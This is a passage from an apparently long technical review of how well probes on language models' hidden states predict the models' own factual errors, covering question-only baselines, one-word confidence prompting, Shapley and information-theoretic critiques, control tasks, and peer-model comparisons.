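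The other results for the 70B model are mostly similar to the 8B model's. On ParaRel, the 70B model's advantage rises from 0.039 to 0.154, an even larger jump. In one case, the choice of measure matters more than the size of the model. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, the 8B probe's advantage is 0.178 in AUROC but only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy (76.3% against 76.0%). Most answers there are wrong, so predicting failure nearly every time already gives high accuracy.

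### Asking for one word

A probe tends to learn whatever pattern is easiest, and the topic is often easier to learn than anything about the model's knowledge. Seo and colleagues therefore looked for a detector input that contains little about the question, and chose the confidence score, the probability that the model gives to its next token. A single probability can encode much less about topic, format or anything else than thousands of numbers can. They conclude that the score is close to pure model-side information.

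With an ordinary prompt, however, the score can be high for the wrong reason. When Llama has to explain *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the *Twilight* series, it tends to start by repeating the title, which it can do whether or not it knows the book. The remedy is SCAO, short for Semantic Compression by Answering in One word, which adds the instruction "You must answer in only one word" to the prompt. Llama's most probable first token is then "Tw", the start of "Twilight", which is not in the question. Across Explain's test questions, the top candidate repeated part of the subject 84.5% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 12.1% with the one-word prompt. (These figures follow the paper's text. Its table has the two columns the other way round, which would make the method counterproductive.)

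The detector averages the probabilities of up to 30 top candidates for the first token and predicts a correct answer when the average is high. Later tokens are less useful because each one makes the next easier to predict. In one example, Llama answers a question about Obama with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The probabilities are near zero up to "Harry Potter", but the rest of the title is almost certain after that, so averaging over the whole answer would suggest high confidence.

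Seo and colleagues justify the method by comparing the model to a search engine. The model scores each possible token by how well its vector matches the final hidden state, much as some search engines match documents to a query. A search for Lincoln finds few close matches if the collection has few documents about him. Similarly, a low confidence score might mean that the model has little stored about the subject. The comparison is loose because the model converts its match scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a weak match can still get a high probability if every other token matches even worse.

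On the controlled datasets, the one-word prompt improved the confidence score every time. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset and version | Ordinary confidence | One-word confidence | Probe | Probe with one-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka, types removed, unseen topics | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons removed | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ParaRel, unseen topics | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.761 |
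| Explain, unseen topics | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 | 0.700 |

One-word confidence beat the probe on three of the four, though only narrowly on HotpotQA. This is impressive for a method that learns almost nothing from training data. On the original datasets the probe was better, by 0.218 on Explain and by 0.195 on ParaRel, where one-word confidence did slightly worse than ordinary confidence. This fits the view that a probe's extra information is most useful when the test contains the same shortcuts as the training set. Combining the probe with one-word confidence raised the advantage on ParaRel's unseen topics from 0.128 to 0.185. With the 70B model on the same topics, however, adding the probe to one-word confidence lowered the score from 0.745 to 0.708.

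The ParaRel results also complicate comparisons between versions of a dataset. Ordinary confidence fell from 0.710 on the original version to 0.595 on unseen topics, even though it relied very little on dataset shortcuts. The questions on unseen topics must therefore be harder to judge by confidence. Some of the change in the probe's score could have the same cause.

Seo and colleagues don't report an advantage for confidence alone. They consider AQE inapplicable because a single number can't encode the question the way a hidden state does. So the claim that confidence is model-side rests on this argument rather than the subtraction. But a single number could still reflect general difficulty if hard questions make every model less confident.

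SCAO does poorly on long answers. On the original Explain, ordinary confidence is no better than chance (0.495) and one-word confidence reaches 0.629, far behind the probe's 0.847. With the 70B model, one-word confidence drops to 0.572. This is unsurprising, since the probability of one word is little help in predicting whether several paragraphs will contain a mistake. Seo and colleagues advise "great caution" about predicting hallucinations in long answers from confidence or hidden states. They limit their own claims to quick recall, which they call System 1 after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

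### How much depends on the baseline

Other researchers have made similar comparisons with different baselines. Kazei trained four baselines on the question text and subtracted the best one's accuracy from the probe's. The simplest used word counts, and the second used measured features of the text, such as its length. The third added the topic to those features, and the fourth also added whether the dataset's author had labelled the question as well known, obscure or about events after the model's training data ended. This label gives the baseline a human estimate of difficulty, which sBERT would have to infer.

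On Kazei's own 784-question dataset, ConfabQA, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test splits. Even a probe with no real signal would tend to show a small advantage, because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

Llama 3.2 3B's probe had a much larger advantage on two other trivia datasets. In samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it beat the best baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and by about 21 on TriviaQA. The advantage on PopQA was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. A small advantage for one model on one dataset therefore doesn't show that hidden states add little in general.

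*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different calculation for models that pass their states through the same layers repeatedly. It adds hidden states to a baseline that already has features of the question and measures the improvement, rather than comparing two separate detectors. The larger detector has everything the baseline has, so a probe that encodes the question poorly isn't penalised. The hidden states came from the first 48 tokens of the response, before the model had stated an answer, and they added about 0.05 to the AUROC. A word-based classifier reading the same 48 tokens captured most of that gain. When the baseline included this classifier, the hidden states added only 0.014, with a margin of error that included zero. The paper explicitly makes no claim about what share of the information in the hidden states is question difficulty.

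The choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of calculation. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) used several text encoders to predict which facts a language model would state correctly. The AUROC rose from 0.679 with the weakest encoder to 0.797 with the strongest for ChatGPT, and from 0.712 to 0.868 for StableLM. Both gaps are larger than the probe's advantage on ParaRel's familiar topics, which an encoder 0.06 better than sBERT would have erased. But a stronger encoder may also store more facts, and then its score would no longer come from question-side information alone.

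## What must hold for that advantage to measure self-knowledge?

On ParaRel's familiar topics, Llama's hidden states predict its mistakes better than sBERT's vectors do, with an AUROC 0.0615 higher. The gap could reflect Llama's own knowledge, or it could mean that Llama encodes questions slightly better than sBERT, a small encoder, does. To treat the whole gap as self-knowledge, Seo and colleagues have to assume that question-side and model-side information contribute additively, that sBERT encodes the questions as well as Llama does, and that the baseline contains no information about Llama. A more basic difficulty is that Llama computes the hidden state from the question, so it isn't obvious how the state could contain anything that the question doesn't.

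### Scores that do not add up

Two invented cases show how additivity can fail. In the first, half of the questions are ordinary trivia and half invite a popular misconception. Within each kind, the model's state strongly favours one answer on half of the questions and weakly favours one on the other half. On ordinary trivia, the strongly favoured answers are always right and the weakly favoured ones always wrong. On the misconception questions the reverse is true, because the strongly favoured answer is the misconception.

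This pattern is an exclusive-or, because the answer is right when either the favourite is strong or the question invites a misconception, but not both. A detector that uses only the kind of question or only the strength of the favourite has an AUROC of 0.5, while one that uses both has an AUROC of 1. The advantage is therefore 0.5, the maximum over a baseline at chance, even though the model-side clue is useless alone, an effect information theorists call synergy.

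The second case, redundancy, is the opposite. A model knows every science fact in the dataset and no history, and an internal signal tracks whether it knows each fact. The signal predicts every label, but so does the subject. The advantage is therefore zero, because the baseline already scores 1 and the probe can't do better.

Additivity can't hold in general because AUROC can't exceed 1.0. If two clues each score 0.80 alone, each beats chance by 0.30, but no detector can beat chance by 0.60. Seo and colleagues support separating the two kinds of information by citing evidence that hidden states encode properties such as truthfulness along separate directions. That evidence is about how a state stores information, and it doesn't make the scores additive. Each clue in the misconception example could also have its own direction.

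A full Shapley value avoids some of this because it also counts what model-side information achieves alone. Let *q* be the AUROC with question-side information alone, *m* the AUROC with model-side information alone, and *b* the AUROC with both. The advantage is then *b* − *q*, and

Shapley value of model-side information = ½ × (*m* − 0.5) + ½ × (*b* − *q*)

One-word confidence could stand in for *m*. Seo and colleagues consider it close to pure model-side information. The table shows both formulas applied to the invented cases and to Llama-3-8B on ParaRel.

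| Case | *q* | *m* | *b* | Advantage | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy (misconceptions) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Redundancy (science and history) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 0.8261 | 0.6923 | 0.8876 | 0.0615 | 0.1269 |
| ParaRel, unseen topics | 0.5755 | 0.7312 | 0.7034 | 0.1279 | 0.1796 |

On familiar topics, model-side information accounts for about a third of the probe's lead over chance by the Shapley value, and 16% by the advantage. The separate leads of the question (0.326) and confidence (0.192) sum to 0.518, well above the probe's lead of 0.388, so the two clues overlap substantially. From familiar to unseen topics, the advantage doubles, while the Shapley value rises by only about 40%.

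These figures are rough, especially because confidence may partly reflect general difficulty. Confidence alone also beats the probe on unseen topics, which shouldn't happen if the probe used everything in the state. Replacing the probe with the detector that combines it with one-word confidence gives Shapley values of 0.128 on familiar topics and 0.208 on unseen ones.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole total among contributors, treats interchangeable contributors alike, gives nothing to a contributor that never helps, and adds up across separate problems. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether such rules suit prediction, where clues interact, and points out that correlated clues distort both Shapley values and simple differences like the advantage. The invented cases illustrate the problem, since the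 Shapley value is 0.25 in both even though the model-side clue alone is worthless in one and perfect in the other.

A more modest reading, which doesn't require additivity, is that the advantage measures how much the model's state improves prediction once the question is available. On that reading, zero is the right result for the science-and-history model, because an observer who knows the question's subject gains nothing from the model's state. But the advantage then doesn't measure how much the state reveals about the model's knowledge, which is what "self-knowledge" suggests.

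### When the baseline reads less well

It is plausible that sBERT identifies topics as well as Llama does, particularly on ParaRel, where the prompts follow templates. But the advantage on ParaRel is so small that a slight difference in how well the two models identify topics could produce all of it.

The model in the earlier example gets 80 of 100 science questions right and 20 of 100 history questions. A probe that detects only the subject, and does so perfectly, has an AUROC of 0.80. If the baseline misidentifies the subject of one question in ten, its "science" group contains 74% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.74. The probe then has an advantage of 0.06, almost exactly the ParaRel figure, even though it has no information about what the model knows beyond the subject of the question.

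Social scientists face the same problem whenever they control for something they can measure only roughly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, this second analysis found a false link between ice cream and deaths 92% of the time. sBERT's vector is like the heat ratings. If it captures the topic imperfectly, the topic information it misses will count as Llama's self-knowledge.

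More data doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the leftover effect of an imperfectly measured control. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%. Similarly, a bigger test set would give a more precise estimate of Llama's advantage, but the advantage could still come from better reading.

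When the predictor is perfectly measured, the false association shrinks steadily as the control improves. Westfall and Yarkoni had suggested that a moderately reliable control could produce more false positives than a very unreliable one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this result to the assumption that the control and the predictor are equally unreliable. Experimenters could therefore compute the advantage against a series of better and better encoders. If it levelled off above zero, poor reading would be a much less likely explanation. However, better encoders also tend to store more facts, which complicates the test.

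Another option is to hold the question fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares right and wrong answers that a model gave to the same question, so differences between questions cannot explain the results. A probe applied to the opening of each response, before the model stated an answer, scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. Token probabilities and question features together did so in 52%.

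But the probe seems to have relied largely on how long each response took to state its answer. The right response took longer in 78% of the 237 pairs, and the probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly, against 52% of the rest. A text classifier, DeBERTa, did about as well as the probe (0.719 against 0.740), while another text reader, based on Qwen, did clearly worse. Comparing the probe with only the Qwen reader would have made the hidden states' advantage look much larger.

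This design also can't be used for prediction in the strict sense. The same question always produces the same hidden state before the model writes its first token, so there are no different states to compare.

### What the labels tell the baseline

The baseline learns from labels that record whether Llama answered each question correctly, 5,575 of them in ParaRel's training set. It therefore uses information about Llama, although Seo and colleagues say it involves none.

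If the baseline were trained on labels from another model that was good at history and bad at science, it would learn to predict failure on science questions. Its AUROC on the first model would then be 0.20 instead of 0.80. The questions and the encoder would be the same, so the entire difference would come from information about the model. AQE is therefore the score of a question combined with a model's track record.

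The subtraction therefore removes something people ordinarily count as self-knowledge. Someone who says "I'm hopeless at history" is reporting a truth about themselves, even though a teacher with the exam marks could say the same. If Llama's state contained a general assessment of its own weakness in history, the baseline could match the predictions based on that assessment, which would then add nothing to the advantage.

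A good reason to use the labels is that the probe and the baseline both learn from them, so the two detectors have the same track record to learn from and differ only in their inputs. This defence does not depend on the claim that the labels contain no information about Llama. It suits the question that Seo and colleagues care about most, which is whether a detector can recognise exceptions, such as a model that knows about Lincoln despite knowing little history. The advantage then measures knowledge of particular facts beyond what a track record reveals, and it will tend to understate broader self-knowledge.

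A related assumption is that any facts sBERT has stored are independent of Llama's, which seems unlikely. A small encoder probably picks up facts about things that many texts mention, and Llama will tend to know those too. If sBERT's vectors distinguish famous names from obscure ones, the baseline can use fame to predict Llama's success, which would raise AQE and lower the advantage.

The more labels the baseline has, the more detailed its record becomes. If every possible question had a label, a lookup table could replace the encoder and make no mistakes, at least if the model always gave the same answer to the same question.

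### The hidden state is a function of the question

Llama's weights are fixed after training, so a given prompt always produces the same hidden state at a given layer and position, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. An observer who knows the weights and the prompt therefore gains no new information from the hidden state.

Information theory makes the point precisely. Claude Shannon's mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write *x* for the question, *h* for the hidden state and *k* for the correctness label. With fixed weights,

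I(*k*; *h* | *x*) = 0

Once the question is known, the hidden state can't vary, so it provides no further information about whether the answer will be right.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) made this argument about grammar. Researchers had trained probes to find out how much BERT, a widely used text encoder, knows about parts of speech. But BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information. If every sentence also gets a different set of vectors, no information is lost either, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about language, whatever BERT knows.

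Language models appear to meet the condition that different inputs get different vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same hidden state at the last token, given random initial weights and ordinary training. The proof has exceptions, such as deliberately rounding the weights or giving two words identical vectors. The researchers also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. They wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's hidden states at all of the prompt's positions.

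So Llama's hidden state uniquely determines the question and contains no other information in Shannon's sense. Seo and colleagues' division of the state into a question-side part and a model-side part has no meaning under that definition of information.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the advantage as a measure of self-knowledge. A predictor with Llama's weights, the answer key and enough computing power could run its own copy of Llama on each question and check the copy's answer. If Llama always picks its most probable token, this predictor would be right every time without using the original's hidden states. No model could have a positive advantage over such a baseline, however good its self-knowledge.

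### An observer who does not know the weights

The conclusion changes if the observer doesn't know the weights. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to have stored the capital of Australia or not. The question is the same in both cases, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. If the hidden state differs between the two cases and the observer can interpret the difference, seeing the state removes that uncertainty. For this observer, the state then contains model-side information, in the ordinary sense that it reveals something about the model.

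But the hidden state adds less as the observer gets more correctness labels for the model's answers. After seeing the model answer that question once, the observer knows the label and gains nothing from the state. Labels for other questions can have a similar, weaker effect.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) built a measure for observers of this kind, who start with some beliefs and update them on a limited set of examples. It compares the observer's average surprise with and without the representation. For this observer, more examples can add information, and so can processing the representation. Information can also hurt, as in their experiments with very few examples, where observers using BERT's high-dimensional vectors predicted worse than observers using only the overall frequency of each label. With unlimited examples and suitable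 initial beliefs, the measure converges to Shannon's.

The measured advantage depends on the size of the training set. With a few hundred labelled questions, a probe with 4,096 inputs might do worse than a baseline with far fewer inputs. With millions of questions, the baseline might learn so much about Llama that the probe would add little. A curve showing the advantage at several sizes would be more informative than one number.

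### Information that a limited predictor can use

Restricting the predictor can also give the advantage a meaning. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could break the code. Anyone who can't break it learns almost nothing from them. Decoding the messages makes them useful without adding Shannon information.

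Their measure specifies a family *V* of predictors that an observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. The usable information in *h* about *k* is

I_V(*h* → *k*) = (lowest average surprise without *h*) − (lowest average surprise with *h*)

where both minima are over predictors in *V*. In the science-and-history example, half of all the answers are right, so a predictor with no input can only say 50% each time, for an average surprise of 1 bit. A predictor that knows the subject can say 80% for science and 20% for history, which lowers the average to 0.72 bits. The subject therefore provides 0.28 bits of usable information. If *V* contains every possible function, the measure is the same as Shannon's.

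Llama's role here is like the decoder's. The wording of a question and Llama's weights together determine whether Llama will answer correctly, but working that out takes an enormous amount of computation. By the end of the question, Llama has done much of it, and the hidden state may hold the result in a form that a three-layer network can read. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. One account of privileged access is based on this difference in how much computation is needed.

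A positive advantage can therefore be real even though the hidden state adds no Shannon information, but it always depends on which predictors are permitted. On ParaRel, a small neural network trained on 5,575 labelled questions predicts Llama's errors better from Llama's hidden states than from sBERT's vectors. Replacing sBERT with a larger encoder, or training the encoder itself on the labels, would enlarge the family of permitted predictors. The best baseline in a larger family can't be worse, so the advantage can only shrink or stay the same, provided the networks train well.

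Xu and colleagues also measure surprise, which penalises a predictor for being confidently wrong, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The two measures can give different estimates of how much a hidden state adds, so an advantage in AUROC does not directly measure usable information.

### Giving the probe the baseline's information

Plain subtraction can also understate what the hidden state adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, consider a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a baseline given the word. The difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

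Their solution is to give the first detector both inputs. With *e* for the baseline's vector and *h* for the hidden state,

plain difference = score(*h*) − score(*e*)

conditional difference = score(*e* and *h*) − score(*e*)

Seo and colleagues compute the advantage as the plain difference, which can be negative even when the conditional difference is positive. Suppose a hidden state carries no information about a question's subject, only an internal signal that orders three-quarters of all pairs correctly. A probe on it has an AUROC of 0.75. The baseline, which uses only the subject, has 0.80, so the plain difference is −0.05. A detector that sorts by subject first and uses the signal to break ties reaches 0.88, so the conditional difference is at least 0.08.

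The choice between the plain and conditional difference changed the conclusions of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the plain difference suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. The conditional difference showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much longer. In ELMo, an older model, the gap between the two upper layers on one part-of-speech task fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

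Conditioning on surface features takes some care, because a probe given both hidden states and surface features may not use both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* first combined 24,576 hidden-state numbers with a handful of surface features. The surface features received 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe scored the same as one using the hidden states alone. The paper fixed this by compressing the hidden states before adding the surface features.

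*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* removes the linear effect of a known shortcut, prompt length, from the hidden state. For each of 2,560 dimensions, it fits a straight line that predicts the value from prompt length and keeps only the remainder. A probe on the remainders can't use a linear effect of length, but it could still use a curved one or anything else about the prompt.

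Conditional probing doesn't solve the problem of a baseline that captures too little of the question. If the baseline's vector misses something, the hidden state can still supply it and be credited with the improvement in prediction, just as ice cream sales were when the heat ratings were poor.

### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe could also learn from the labels how hard different questions are, because the hidden state identifies the question. Llama would then contribute little more than an encoding of the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. Representations should not encode random labels, so any success should come from the probe recognising words and memorising their labels.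 They define selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on this control task.

A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate, at 97.3%, but learned 92.8% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The probe that Seo and colleagues use has hidden layers of 100 and 30 units, so it can probably memorise to some extent, but finding out how much would require a control task.

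Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reject the idea behind the check. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, so they argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also object that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, and ask why a good probe should be bad at that. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

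For self-knowledge, the answer to this dispute depends on what the probe is for. If the aim is to predict Llama's errors, the most accurate probe is best, even if it has learned to judge the difficulty of questions itself. But such a probe makes it harder to find out what Llama's own processing contributes, so Hewitt and Liang's concern applies when that is the aim.

Control tasks can also address the problem of unequal reading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will recover a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other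 link between the states and the labels. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same shuffle would work on ParaRel. Experimenters could shuffle Llama's correctness labels among questions in the same category and train a second probe on the same hidden states. That probe could learn which categories Llama is bad at but nothing about individual questions. Since it gets the topic from Llama's states, it wouldn't be limited by how well sBERT captures the topic. But a shuffle controls only for groups that someone has identified. Within a category, the probe trained on the real labels could still use how famous a name is or how a prompt is worded.

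### Positive, zero and negative advantages

A positive advantage shows that, for a given probe, encoder and set of labels, the model's errors were easier to predict from its hidden states than from the encoder's vector. That can justify using the hidden states in a practical detector. Treating the advantage as evidence of self-knowledge also requires some reason to think that the encoder captured the question well enough, and a smaller advantage requires a stronger reason. A small advantage can also arise by chance. After testing probes on randomly permuted labels, Kazei warns against treating margins of about one percentage point as evidence.

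An advantage of zero shows only that looking inside the model didn't help this probe beat this baseline. The model may have no internal record of what it knows. It may have a perfect record that matches the split between subjects, as in the science-and-history case. Or it may have a record in a form the probe can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information in a highly nonlinear form, little of which a limited predictor can use.

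In Xu and colleagues' theory, a predictor may always ignore an input, so neither usable information nor the conditional difference can be negative. A measured advantage can still be negative, because real networks don't always learn to ignore an unhelpful input. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured how much more information about parts of speech they could extract from BERT's vectors than from a simpler set of word vectors. The result for Turkish was −0.13 bits, although the true quantity they were estimating can't be below zero. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

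Kazei's probe on Qwen3-1.7B also fell 2.5 percentage points below the best baseline on the 153 obscure questions in ConfabQA, a difference within the noise. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, where predicting failure nearly every time gives high accuracy, the advantage can be positive on one measure and negative on another. One of Seo and colleagues' detectors, which combines the probe with ordinary confidence, has an advantage there of about −0.6 percentage points in accuracy but 0.185 in AUROC, one of the largest AUROC advantages in the study.

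## Does a model's own state predict its errors better than another model's?

An advantage over sBERT might only mean that Llama represents questions better than a small encoder does. Experimenters can test this with a peer-model baseline, which replaces sBERT with a peer, another language model of about Llama's size. They give the peer the same questions, save its hidden states, and train a probe on them to predict whether Llama answered correctly. Llama is the target, the model whose errors the probes predict. A probe on the target's own states is a self-probe, and one on the peer's states is a peer probe.

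A peer probably processes text about as well as the target, and it also stores many facts. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a fact that one lacks is often missing from the others too. If the peer's hidden state indicates that it can't name a film's director, the target will probably fail to do so as well.

Beating its peers is therefore a harder test for a target model than beating sBERT. But a tie with a peer doesn't show that the target lacks self-knowledge, because the peer's knowledge of its own limits may also predict the target's errors.

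### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022 to test whether P(IK), their models' trained estimate of the chance of answering correctly, measured only general difficulty. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained both to produce P(IK) on trivia questions.

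The two models, A and B, got many of the same questions right. The useful cases were the test questions that only one of them could answer:

| Which model answered correctly | Number of questions | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right. General difficulty alone can't explain this, because a predictor that judged only difficulty would rate the same group of questions higher for both models. However, each model had trained on its own correctness labels, and could have learned from them which subjects it was good at. A question-only baseline can learn the same thing from those labels.

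The researchers also ran a cross-training test, which rules out that explanation. They trained one copy of each model on A's labels and another on B's labels. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, a copy of it should predict its results better than a copy of the other model trained on the same labels. The table gives the AUROC and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better).

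| Starting model | AUROC on A's labels | Brier on A's labels | AUROC on B's labels | Brier on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.1491 | 0.8460 | 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.1497 | 0.8717 | 0.1443 |

Model B's state predicted B's errors better than model A's state did, by 0.026 in AUROC, but the two states predicted A's errors equally well. Results were similar on only the questions where the models differed.

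The result may be lopsided because B is a better predictor in general. Averaging cancels out an overall difference in skill, because each model appears once in each average as predictor and once as target. The average AUROC was 0.8675 when the models predicted their own errors and 0.8546 when they predicted each other's. The self-prediction advantage is therefore about 0.013, which is small and comes without a margin of error.

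### Qwen and Llama predicting each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cross-training test with much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same length, so training should affect them in similar ways. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The models wrote full responses, and another model with access to the correct answers graded them.

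Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 labelled examples to output "yes" or "no" for whether a named model would answer correctly, and its probability of "yes" was the score. In a second version, the predictor also received that model's response, so the task became detecting errors instead of predicting them. As with P(IK), training changed the predictor's weights, so these predictors are not strictly probes.

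| Predictor | Target | AUROC from the question | AUROC with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the response was available, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did, and it predicted Llama's errors better than its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's success to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. Qwen can probably recognise many of Llama's wrong answers because it knows the right ones. Its own wrong answers are harder for it to recognise because it would check them against the same knowledge that produced them.

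When the predictors weren't given the response, they were about equally accurate. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Always predicting that Llama would be right would have been about 78% accurate, and always predicting that Qwen would be right would have matched both predictors on Qwen's results. Xiao and colleagues take the similar accuracies as evidence that models have little or no privileged access to their own correctness. Because a constant guess does about as well, however, these accuracies can't show whether either model has such access.

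AUROC is more informative here. From the question alone, average AUROC is 0.755 when a model predicts itself and 0.743 when it predicts the other model, a difference of about 0.01. Two pairs of smaller models give differences of 0.009 (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and 0.005 (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B). All three differences favour self-prediction, as the 2022 result did. However, two of the paper's tables give different AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, 0.719 and 0.730, so repeating an experiment can change a score by about as much as these differences. The data are compatible with no self-prediction advantage or with one of about 0.01.

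Training might also have hidden an advantage that the original models had, so Xiao and colleagues had five models predict themselves and each other without training. The average AUROC was 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for predicting others. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, but it predicted itself less well than it predicted any of the other four. Mistral-7B predicted itself better than it predicted the others, but every other model predicted Mistral better than Mistral did.

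### One predictor for many models

If self-prediction has no special value, one predictor could learn from the graded responses of many models. Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor, a generalized correctness model, by training Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models. They compared it with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on the graded responses of one model. On MMLU, the general predictor had a higher AUROC for every target model, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose responses it had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.853 for a predictor trained on those responses.

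The target's identity mattered little. In a version that showed the predictor only the question and the chosen option, removing the target's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned evidently applied to all the models, and some of it also applied to another dataset. After training only on MMLU, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, the same as a specific predictor trained on that dataset, although its probabilities were much less accurate until the researchers adjusted them.

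This result is useful for deciding when to trust a model, but it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge. The general predictor received eight times as many graded responses as each specific one, and its input usually included the answer it had to judge. It could therefore rely on information about which answers are true. When Qwen3-8B was the target, the general predictor scored 0.867 and the specific one 0.835. Both started from Qwen3-8B, so the comparison shows the value of a broader record of responses, but not whether a different model can predict Qwen3-8B's errors as well as Qwen3-8B itself can.

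### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* argues that agreement between models can hide self-knowledge. If two models succeed and fail on the same questions, a peer probe can predict the target's errors well by detecting whether the peer will be right. The self-probe then has no visible advantage, even if the target's state accurately records what the target knows.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three factual recall datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the question's last token, taken from every fifth layer, and the main results average the AUROC over layers. The researchers define the premium gap as the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe. Using the best of several outside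 probes puts the self-probe at a slight disadvantage.

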